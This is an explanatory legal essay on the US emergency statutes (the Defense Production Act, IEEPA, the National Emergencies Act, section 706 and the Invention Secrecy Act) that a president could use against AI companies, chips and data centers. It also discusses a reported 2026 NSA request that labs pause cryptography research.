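# Emergency powers the US government could use over AI companies, chips and data centers

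## What emergency powers are, and what a government might want from an AI company

In United States law, emergency powers are powers that Congress has given the president in advance, by statute, for use in a crisis. They let the executive branch do within days what would normally need a new law. For example, it can require a factory to fill a government order before others, freeze a foreign company's assets, or close a telephone exchange. The three statutes that matter most to companies that build AI date from 1934, 1950 and 1977, long before large AI models existed. They cover the industry only because Congress used general terms, such as "materials, services, and facilities" in one and "any property" in another.

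A president who wants to command a private company generally needs such a statute, though not every president has accepted this. Theodore Roosevelt thought it his duty to do whatever the nation needed unless the Constitution or a law forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, answered that a president has "no undefined residuum of power." The Congressional Research Service's history *National Emergency Powers* (2021) includes both statements. When private property is at stake, the courts have stayed closer to Taft's view, most famously in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the nation's steel mills. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case over President Trump's emergency tariffs, the government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime and based its entire defense on one statute.

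An emergency does not suspend the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service notes that the text allows suspension only of habeas corpus, the right to have a judge examine one's detention. Courts can also review disputes over how a president uses emergency authority.

The argument for granting such powers in advance is that they let the government act quickly. Suppose a hostile government obtains an AI model that can break into the control systems of power plants. Utilities would need their software checked and patched within days, but the computing capacity for that work would be in commercial data centers, in use by other customers. Congress would be unlikely to pass a bill in time to free up that capacity.

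But a president could also use the same powers to gain control of AI for himself. An order giving the government priority access to computing capacity could help during a cyberattack, but a president with a different motive could use it to equip his own agencies and leave everyone else short. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergencies can "afford a ready pretext for usurpation", and Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the line in the tariff decision.

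An emergency order can achieve its purpose before Congress or a court rules on it. In the spring of 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He told Congress in July that he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify his actions. Congress did approve the larger army. Timing may matter more with AI than it did in 1861, because once a lab has handed over a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), a court can order the file returned but can hardly be sure that no copy remains.

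### Three kinds of trigger

In 1973 a Senate committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive branch extraordinary authority in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the vast majority as dormant until a president activates them. A smaller group needs no activation. An AI company can most usefully sort these laws by what a president must do before using them.

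The main standing power, which a president can use without first declaring an emergency, is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Its core clause, *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, lets the president decide that a contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and require a supplier to perform it ahead of all other work. He can also require any company he finds capable of the work to accept the contract. Employment contracts are exempt, so he can't use the clause to order a particular engineer into a government job. The clause also covers allocation, the power to decide how materials, services and facilities are shared among users.

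All of this depends on the definition of "national defense", which has broadened. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), it now covers natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies as well as military preparedness. Critics think it has become too broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Grabow mainly objects to subsidies for favored industries, but the same definition applies to compulsory orders.

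Standing powers can expire. The DPA has always had a sunset, a date on which it expires unless Congress extends it, though the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that are exempt. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it and in December extended it to September 30, 2026. The August 2026 text of a stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) contained a further extension. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the resulting law, signed in September, funds federal agencies only through December 11. A company that receives a compulsory order under the act should first check that the act was in force that day.

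Other powers become available only when the president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The most important for AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and must declare an emergency to deal with it. He may then, among other things, "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Most American sanctions are based on this statute. They usually work by blocking property, which means freezing it so that no one may deal in it without a government license. A president could use IEEPA to stop an American cloud provider from renting chips to a Chinese customer. It gives him much less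 power over dealings in which no foreigner has any interest.

The narrowest trigger is in section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which requires the president to proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States" before using its powers over wire communication. For radio stations, a proclamation of "public peril or disaster or other national emergency" is enough. Once the wire power is triggered, the president may suspend the federal rules for wire facilities, close the facilities and remove their equipment, or place them under a government department, with compensation to the owners. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. It is hard to say whether a modern data center is a facility "for wire communication", since Congress did not have data centers in mind when it wrote the provision.

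In all three cases, the president makes the finding that triggers the power, without a prior vote in Congress. The cases differ in how much he must say publicly. A DPA order needs only a judgment about national defense, but to use the wire power he must tell the country that there is a war or a threat of war. Few presidents would do that just to get computing time, so government lawyers with a choice would probably start with the DPA.

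### Who holds the chips

A trigger determines when the president may act. He would deal with the companies that control compute (the chips, servers and data centers that train and run AI models), and different companies control different parts of it.

Accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's make up most of the world's AI compute, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and together with chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei, they account for the vast majority. Most chip designers pay a manufacturer, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, to make their chips. The US government has no direct authority over TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

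Other companies then buy the chips and install them in data centers that they own or lease from property developers. Epoch AI estimates that five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, often rent the computing capacity they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity used by five of them, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data center accelerator. The estimates are very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

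| Lab | Estimated compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Almost all rented from cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Almost all rented from cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mainly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mainly its parent, SpaceX |

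A sector is easier for a government to direct when it has few owners. Five companies, all headquartered in the United States, own most of the world's AI compute, whereas rationing wheat would mean dealing with thousands of farms. An order can also affect a lab that it doesn't name. If the government required Microsoft and Oracle to put its own work first, OpenAI could lose computing time without receiving an order itself. These dependencies have become more complicated, as SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, its competitors in AI.

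The 71% figure, however, counts chips by owner rather than location, and some of them are abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier labs, although their share is rising. A government that only wanted capacity could take a lot from other users before it had to interrupt the training of a frontier model.

### Six things a government might demand

Orders to AI companies could take many forms, but nearly all of them come down to one or more of six demands.

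| Demand | Example |
|---|---|
| Serve the government first | A cloud provider must run a Navy job this week and move a bank's job to next month. |
| Hand over capacity | A data center must reserve 20,000 accelerators for the national laboratories until further notice. |
| Change a model | A lab must retrain its model so that it no longer refuses certain military tasks. |
| Disclose information | A lab must report the size of its training runs and the results of its safety tests. |
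| Stop work | A lab must halt a training run that officials consider dangerous. |
| Surrender control | Federal officials take over the running of a data center from its owner. |

The demands differ in how much of the business they leave in the company's hands. A company that must serve the government first is still paid for its usual product and returns to its other customers afterwards. Handing over capacity is harsher because other customers may get nothing for months, though the owner still runs the machines. Surrendering control is the harshest because the company no longer makes any of the decisions.

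Changing a model does not fit neatly on that scale. It may cost little money and use little capacity, but it requires the company to make something it has chosen not to make. The Pentagon made a demand of this kind in February 2026, when it gave Anthropic an ultimatum backed by the possible use of the DPA, according to the Associated Press article *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The government's lawyer would call the altered model a "service" that the lab can supply. The lab's lawyer would reply that the power to put government orders first applies only to products the lab already offers.

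The statutes match some demands much better than others. The DPA's wording plainly covers priority for existing services, and its allocation clause is the most natural basis for an order to hand over capacity. IEEPA can be used to stop a transaction if a foreign interest is involved. Section 706 is unusual because it expressly allows both closure and government control, but it applies only to communications facilities. The DPA once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A president who claimed that the surviving clauses still grant it would have to explain why Congress dropped it.

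### The major questions doctrine, and two kinds of resolution

An argument of that kind would soon face the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an executive claim to vast power needs clear authorization from Congress. Under the doctrine, judges consider how much money is at stake, how politically significant the claim is, and whether any earlier president read the law that way. If the claim is extraordinary, they want the statute to grant the power plainly, even if the dictionary definitions of its words could cover it. In 2023 the Court used this reasoning to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, which the government had based on a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

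In the tariff case six justices agreed that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but only three of them, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and he could cite the student debt case, where the Court had already rejected a similar argument. He also relied heavily on the fact that tariffs are taxes, which belong to Congress, and he acknowledged that Congress may well mean to give a president wide latitude in national security matters. An order for priority cloud time would probably be upheld, since the DPA explicitly provides for compelled priority, but an order taking over a frontier lab under the same clause would be less likely to survive.

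Congress can also respond to an emergency order itself, and how easily it can do so depends on the type of resolution required. Joint and concurrent resolutions each have to pass both houses, but only a joint resolution goes to the president, who can sign or veto it like a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Ending a declared national emergency requires a joint resolution, so, as Roberts observed, Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end one against the president's will.

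Section 706 still lets Congress end the president's power over wire communications "by concurrent resolution", an older and easier method because he cannot veto it. Without such a resolution, the power lasts until six months after the war or threat of war ends. But in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot alter legal rights by votes that bypass the president. The clause is therefore in serious doubt, and a president who had proclaimed a threat of war could argue that Congress needs two thirds of both houses, enough to override his veto, to end his powers early.

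## Declaring a national emergency

Until the 1970s a president could declare a national emergency and leave it in force indefinitely, along with every power that depended on it. In 1973 the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency examined how much power presidents had accumulated this way. Its report, *Emergency Powers Statutes* (Senate Report 93-549, 1973), identified about 470 provisions granting emergency powers. The foreword lists four emergencies then in effect. Franklin Roosevelt declared the first in March 1933, during a banking crisis, Harry Truman declared the second in December 1950, during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon declared the other two in March 1970 and August 1971.

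The committee's staff had to work with the executive branch and the Library of Congress just to compile the list. Frank Church and Charles Mathias, the co-chairmen of the Senate Special Committee, wrote that many people had known Congress had delegated a great deal, but "of how much power, no one knew." Becky Little writes for History.com that the bombing of Cambodia and the Watergate scandal were coming to light during the inquiry, and that Congress had begun to re-examine executive power more systematically.

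The result was the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), now at 50 U.S.C. 1601-1651. It ended the powers that rested on the four old emergencies, after a two-year grace period, and set a procedure for new ones.

### From declaration to renewal

The National Emergencies Act controls when a president may use other statutes that Congress reserved for emergencies, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It does not itself let a president freeze, seize or order anything. Section 1651 of Title 50 exempts a few laws, mostly on federal property and procurement. The Act also does not govern standing powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act.

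Under section 1621 the president must "specifically" declare a national emergency, so a speech about a crisis does not activate emergency powers. He must send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. Congress does not vote on it, and there is no waiting period. Although the Act refers to a proclamation, presidents usually declare emergencies by executive order. Of the 91 declarations up to June 2026 in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), 83 were made by executive order.

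The president must then specify the provisions of law under which he and his officials will act. Section 1631 bars them from exercising any emergency power "unless and until" he does. Without this step, the proclamation has no legal effect, according to *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. He can name the provisions in the declaration or in a later executive order, which he must also publish in the Federal Register and send to Congress.

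A president can add powers to a national emergency after declaring it. Donald Trump declared the COVID-19 emergency on March 13, 2020, and two weeks later issued an order that added the power to call up military reservists. In December 2003, George W. Bush was still adding to the emergency he had declared more than two years earlier over the September 11 attacks. A company should therefore read the later orders as well as the original declaration.

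Presidents have not always been careful about the formalities of declaring an emergency. When Bush suspended federal wage rules in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005, his proclamation referred to a national emergency but did not cite the National Emergencies Act. According to the Brennan Center, he cited the Act only in the proclamation revoking the suspension eight weeks later.

Section 1641 requires the president to keep a file and index of all his significant orders, including executive orders and proclamations. Each executive agency must do the same for the rules and regulations it issues under the declaration. All of these documents must go to Congress promptly, and confidentially where appropriate. The president must also report the government's total spending "directly attributable" to the emergency powers within 90 days after each six-month period, with a final report due within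 90 days after the emergency ends.

These reports cover only what the government spends, so Congress would learn little from them about what an order costs an AI company. If an order forced a cloud provider to turn away customers, the reports would not include the lost revenue.

The Act also sets no penalty for a late or missing report. A company's lawyer could argue that a president who ignores the reporting duties loses the emergency powers, because under section 1621 they remain in effect "only in accordance with this Act". The wording allows that reading, but a late spending report could then end an entire sanctions program, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

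An emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. To do so, he must publish a notice in the Federal Register and send it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. The notice can be short. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) explains the renewal in one sentence, which says that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in January 1981.

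If no notice appears, the emergency lapses. Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the electricity grid in May 2020. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone had formally ended or continued it, so under the Act it expired in May 2021. In August 2026 Trump declared a new emergency on the same subject.

The deadline for renewing an emergency each year is the anniversary of its original declaration. The Brennan Center lists an emergency over Iran's oil industry as having "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, because the renewal notices of January 2017 and March 2018 were more than a year apart. But Bill Clinton declared that emergency on March 15, 1995, and both notices came within the 90 days before a March 15 anniversary, so there was no gap under the Act's wording.

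A president can also end an emergency early by proclamation, and Congress can do so by joint resolution, as it did with COVID-19 in April 2023. The National Emergencies Act requires each house to meet every six months to consider such a vote. *Toward Comprehensive Reform of America's Emergency Law Regime*, a law journal article, reported that Congress had held only one in almost four decades.

Once an emergency ends, officials can no longer use the powers that depended on it. But the Act lets pending legal proceedings continue and keeps penalties for earlier violations in force, so a chip exporter that broke a sanctions rule in June could still be punished after the emergency ended in September. The Act also doesn't require the government to undo what it did during the emergency.

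### No definition and no limit on renewals

The *National Emergencies Act* does not define "national emergency." An earlier draft would have allowed a declaration only if the president found it "essential" to defending the Constitution or to the "common defense, safety, or well-being" of the country. Congress dropped that test, and the final text just authorizes the president to declare an emergency. The test would have been loose, since nearly any serious problem affects the country's well-being, but it would have required the president to make a finding that opponents could attack.

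The Cato Institute argues that the open-ended wording and deferential courts have let presidents declare almost anything an emergency. Its example is Trump's threat in early 2026, later dropped, to impose tariffs on NATO allies over Greenland. No invasion of Greenland was imminent, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the threat by saying, "The national emergency is avoiding a national emergency." The legal publication Lawfare similarly criticizes the energy emergency Trump declared on his first day back in office as a tool for getting around Congress.

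The statutes a president names can impose tests that the Act does not, such as IEEPA's requirement that the threat be largely foreign. If American criminals used an American model to attack American banks, the president could validly declare an emergency but would have trouble using IEEPA. A company that wants to contest an order will therefore usually do better to challenge the use of the named statute than the declaration itself.

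The Act also puts no limit on the number of renewals. The oldest emergency still in force is the one over Iran, which Jimmy Carter declared on November 14, 1979. Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, and it is now 47 years old. Roosevelt's banking emergency was 40 years old when the Senate committee objected to it. Trump also renewed the September 11 emergency in 2026, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

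Presidents may renew an old emergency because American sanctions on a country usually depend on one, and letting it lapse would release the property that the government has frozen. But emergencies can outlast their original purpose. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraqi assets but left the emergency itself in place. Trump renewed it in May 2026.

About 50 national emergencies are in force. The Cato Institute counted 50 in early 2026, 16 of them declared by Trump. The Pacific Legal Foundation, in *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, puts the number at 51. Trump has since declared the grid emergency, though others may have lapsed.

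Critics who compare this figure with the four emergencies in effect in 1973 exaggerate the growth in presidential power. Those four proclamations activated hundreds of provisions at once, whereas a modern declaration activates only the statutes that the president names. Most of today's emergencies support sanctions on a particular country or group. The length of emergencies has changed less than Congress hoped. Congress meant the annual renewal to make presidents reconsider each emergency, but for many emergencies it has become routine.

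### An emergency over AI-enabled cyberattacks

Suppose that in early 2027 foreign hackers use AI agents to break into American hospitals and water systems. The president plans to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to stop American cloud companies from renting AI chips to the hackers and their suppliers.

The president may be able to use an existing emergency. Obama declared one over "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities" in April 2015, and Trump renewed it in March 2026. The Brennan Center lists Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, among the orders that amended it. If the new attacks fit the 2015 description, the president can issue another order under that emergency, as long as he keeps renewing it. His lawyers might still prefer a new declaration that describes the AI threat directly, because it would give a court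 a clearer account of what the president found and why.

The White House's new grid order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is a model for drafting such a declaration. It cites the growth of data centers and AI as a reason an attack on the grid would now do more damage. Its opening sentence names IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act. The first section describes the threat, makes the finding that IEEPA requires, and declares the emergency. A later section delegates to the energy secretary the task of reporting to Congress.

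If the president signed a similar order on cyberattacks on March 1, 2027, the calendar would look like this:

| Date | What must happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The president signs the order, names IEEPA in it, and sends it to Congress immediately. |
| Within about a week | The order appears in the Federal Register. |
| From March 1 onward | The White House and the agencies keep their files of orders and rules and send copies to Congress promptly. |
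| By September 1, 2027 | Each house of Congress meets to consider a vote on ending the emergency. |
| By the end of November 2027 | The president, or an official he has chosen, reports the first six months' spending. |
| December 2, 2027 to February 29, 2028 | The president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress. Otherwise the emergency ends on March 1. |
| By the end of May 2028 | The second spending report is due. |

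The Act sets no deadline in days for publication in the Federal Register. Trump signed the grid order on Wednesday, August 26, 2026, and the Federal Register published it the following Monday. The order restricts transactions begun after August 26 if the energy secretary finds them too risky. Under a similar order, a cloud company that waited for publication before checking its foreign customers could sign a contract that the government later prohibits.

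Suppose the cyber order names only IEEPA, and two weeks later the Pentagon wants to call up reservists with cybersecurity skills. That power comes from a different emergency statute, so the Pentagon has to wait until the president names that statute in a further order, as Trump did during the pandemic. The same rule protects companies. If an agency ordered a data center to act under an emergency statute the president had never named, the owner would have a strong argument that the agency had no authority to do so.

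The protection might be brief, because the president could sign an order naming the missing statute the same day. But the words "unless and until" suggest that the correction is not retroactive. If the agency issued its command on March 15 and the president named the statute on March 20, the government would struggle to justify a fine for disobeying it during those five days.

This defense would not help against a DPA order for cloud time, because the DPA is a standing power.

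## Powers that a declared emergency makes available

A president who declares a national emergency can choose among 137 statutory powers, according to the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018). Another 13 become available only if Congress declares the emergency. The center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, last updated the list in June 2024, so the list leaves out anything Congress has passed since.

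The researchers started from earlier inventories. For each provision, they recorded the subject, the words that trigger it and when presidents have used it. They also graded each one by how much it restricts the president, from not at all to substantially. Some of the 137 provisions require more than a declaration. One, for example, applies only if the emergency "requires use of the armed forces."

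To find past uses, the researchers searched Westlaw, a legal database, for documents that cite each provision. For many provisions they found none. Of the 12 provisions on land management, they found a use of only one. It lets the government take back airports that it gave to states and cities after the Second World War, and officials used it during the Korean War. Finding no documents is weak evidence that a power has never been used, since officials can act without leaving a document that Westlaw would index. The guide itself mentions a rule on replacing Pentagon staff with contractors, which arbitrators had relied on although no president had formally invoked it.

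The Congressional Research Service has published tables of the emergencies that presidents have declared, which show how often presidents use the system. The Brennan Center's guide instead lists the powers that a declared emergency makes available. The Senate committee's 1973 count of about 470 provisions is closer in purpose to the guide. But different people compiled the two lists half a century apart, so the lower figure today does not mean that Congress has repealed two thirds of the president's emergency powers.

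### Why the number of powers is a poor measure of danger

Many of the 150 powers are trivial. In an emergency the government may close Fort McHenry to visitors and use it for military purposes, keep more than ten retired admirals on active duty, or convert a nature reserve on an island in the Panama Canal to other uses.

The total also includes recent additions that hardly matter. The Brennan Center listed 136 powers in September 2019 and now lists 150. At least 11 of the current entries come from two defense acts passed since then, and five of those only let the Pentagon postpone surveys and assessments of discrimination and sexual harassment.

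A single power can matter more than all of these together. For example, one provision lets a president suspend the rules on chemical and biological weapons, including the ban on testing them on human subjects. IEEPA and section 706 are also important, though they add very little to the count.

The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* describes many of the powers as "measured and sensible" and others as "the stuff of authoritarian regimes." The count of these powers is useful as evidence that Congress has delegated a great deal without keeping track of it. A better way to judge the danger to a particular company is to ask which powers can reach its property, staff or contracts, and very few can.

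### The minor powers that could affect AI

IEEPA and section 706 are the most important of these powers for AI, and a few statutes on taking over factories may also matter. Most of the other relevant powers concern money, land and people.

| Provision | What it allows | Trigger | Limit | Uses on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 2808 | The Pentagon may build military facilities with money left over from canceled or cheaper projects | War, or a national emergency that requires use of the armed forces | $100 million for domestic projects, $500 million for overseas ones | 1990, 2001, 2019 |
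| Public Law 85-804 (50 U.S.C. 1431-1435) | Agencies with defense functions may sign, amend or prepay contracts without following the usual contract laws | A national emergency, and six months afterwards | Caps on amounts, and other restrictions | Continual since 1958 |
| 50 U.S.C. 4533(a)(7) | The president may waive limits on DPA support for domestic industry | A national emergency, or his own finding that a shortage would severely impair defense | Waives only that section's limits | None found |
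| 10 U.S.C. 12302 | The military may call up members of the Ready Reserve without their consent | A national emergency | One million people at a time, for up to 24 months | 1991, 2001, 2020 |
| 7 U.S.C. 4208 | The government may acquire farmland without applying the laws that protect it | A national emergency | National defense purposes only | None found |

The construction power would let the Pentagon start building a data center on a military base without asking Congress for new money, but not a large one. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $100 million would buy 4,000 accelerators and leave nothing for the building. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs have several hundred thousand or more. It is also doubtful that chips count as construction.

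The history of this power is more worrying than its size. Presidents first used it for the Gulf War and after the September 11 attacks. In 2019 Donald Trump used it for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Elizabeth Goitein (2025) treats this as a break with a tradition of presidential self-restraint, because illegal crossings were near a 40-year low and Trump said, "I didn't need to do this." A president could try the same thing to build government data centers that Congress would not fund.

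Public Law 85-804 would probably be more useful. An agency could pay a cloud provider in advance, or improve the terms of a contract that a lab wanted to abandon. In 2014 Barack Obama used the law so that the US Agency for International Development could hire contractors whose staff would be exposed to Ebola. A lab might want similar treatment before it agreed to test a model for dangerous abilities on the government's behalf. The law requires a national emergency, but that is hardly an obstacle because about 50 are in force. It gives agencies more freedom in making contracts, but companies still have to agree to them.

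Unlike the DPA, the reserve power can compel individual employees to work for the government. If a lab's engineer belongs to the Ready Reserve, the military can call her up for two years without her consent or her employer's. The power would reach only the few employees who have joined the reserves, and it would give the government their labor but not the lab's chips or models.

### Secrecy orders and what they miss

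The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 looks more promising for a government that wants to stop an AI discovery from spreading. The government can use it without declaring an emergency, which only affects how long secrecy orders last. Under 35 U.S.C. 181, the secretary of defense or the head of another designated defense agency can decide that publishing an invention would harm national security. The agency notifies the commissioner of patents, who must issue a secrecy order, as Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains. The patent office withholds the patent and keeps the application secret, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order.

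An order normally lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. During a national emergency declared by the president, an order stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. The Act does not require the emergency to be related to the invention. On a literal reading, one of today's long-running sanctions emergencies might be enough to keep an order in force, though a court could well find that reading too generous to the government.

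The government uses this power regularly. It issued 121 new orders and rescinded 20 in fiscal 2016, leaving 5,680 in effect at the end of the year (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). By September 2018, 5,792 were in effect, and the government had not released its current criteria for issuing them (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Some orders last for decades. Gerald Ross applied for a patent on an anti-jamming device in October 1977 and did not receive it until June 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

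But the order requires a patent application. Suppose an unreleased model discovers a much faster way to break a common form of encryption, and the lab's researchers describe the method in an internal report. They have no reason to seek a patent, since they would have to publish the method, and a purely mathematical discovery would probably not qualify anyway. Without an application, the patent office cannot impose an order.

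Model weights are out of reach for the same reason. A lab protects them by keeping them secret, which doesn't require a patent. If the lab applied for a patent on a new training technique, the government could forbid it to disclose the technique. The government might then argue that releasing weights trained with the technique would also disclose it, but it would have to show that outsiders could work out the technique from the weights.

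Even a valid secrecy order would let the lab continue its research, because the order restricts only disclosure. The Act offers little to officials who want the research itself to stop. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, reportedly wanted that in late 2026.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

On December 3, 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

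VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs started the conversation themselves. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the government that progress on the mathematics behind encryption was faster than they had expected. They thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute, though they had not done so. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

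Accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that Google's research had stopped in November, and one of them said that Anthropic had paused in October. VandeHei reported that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied. On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

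The labs' joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), does not settle the matter. The two companies confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they were not enthusiastic about one.

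None of these accounts cites a statute, and neither did the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, when he commented on the labs' statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes him as calling on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord." His appeal to their commitment suggests that the government was relying on cooperation.

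On the public evidence, the NSA made a request and the president invoked no emergency power. If he had declared a new emergency, he would have had to publish the declaration and name the statutes he meant to use. A private order under a standing power, or under an emergency already in force, is harder to rule out, though nobody has reported one.

The request fits a pattern from earlier in the year. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A 2026 executive order had also given the NSA's director a say in when officials share the results of classified model tests with developers, according to a letter from the Office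 of Senator Budd (2026). By October the administration had a broader framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, criticized the framework because the government had not published it, leaving even basic points unclear, such as which models it covers.

Informal requests let the government act within days without revealing what it is worried about, and they leave companies some room to negotiate. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden role in reviewing models to "a secret regulatory regime", yet considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. But informal requests also avoid the procedures that apply to emergency orders. The NSA did not have to make a formal finding or report to Congress, and a lab that complied would find it hard to show a court what the government had required.

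Reuters reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or how the government would impose them.

A binding rule would need a legal basis, and the emergency statutes don't offer an obvious one. The Invention Secrecy Act fails for the reasons above, and IEEPA would help mainly where foreigners are involved. A rule could also conflict with the First Amendment. Alex Mark and Scher (2025), who work on AI policy and safety, argue that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, it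 would be harder for the government to suppress a mathematical proof than to restrict the model that found it.

A ban also might not work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those rough estimates are right, American labs could lose much of their lead during a long pause, including in finding weaknesses that defenders need to fix.

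### Orders drafted in advance

Presidents also have classified emergency orders ready to sign, called presidential emergency action documents. Government lawyers draft these proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress for use in a catastrophe. The practice began under Dwight Eisenhower as part of planning for a nuclear attack.

No president has published one of these documents, so outsiders know about them only from other records. Government papers from the 1950s and 1960s describe drafts that would have let officials detain people they considered dangerous and censor the news. Records that George W. Bush's presidential library released in 2022 show that his administration reviewed the documents after the September 11 attacks. Those records also indicate that at least one draft was meant to implement the powers in section 706.

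A draft has no legal force until the president signs it, and signing it cannot give him a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. If the order uses an emergency statute, he must still publicly declare the emergency and name the statute. Preparing the draft in advance saves time. Within hours of an attack, a cloud company could receive a complete order with the legal arguments already worked out, when its own lawyers had only begun to read the statute. It is not publicly known whether any current draft deals with AI data centers.

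## Ordering chips and cloud capacity under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), chiefly 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), gives the president three powers that could compel a company to supply computing capacity: priority, compelled acceptance and allocation. None requires a declared emergency, though a House bill, H.R. 7688, would change that.

The power to compel acceptance of contracts supports the priority power, since a company could otherwise avoid putting the government first by turning the contract down. Allocation, the power to distribute resources among users, can affect companies that have no government contract. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes priority as routine in defense purchasing, including for software and IT services, and compelled acceptance and allocation as largely untested.

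### What counts as national defense

All three powers depend on a judgment about national defense. The Act defines national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and directly related activities. The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure covers physical and computer systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact on national security", which includes economic security and public health.

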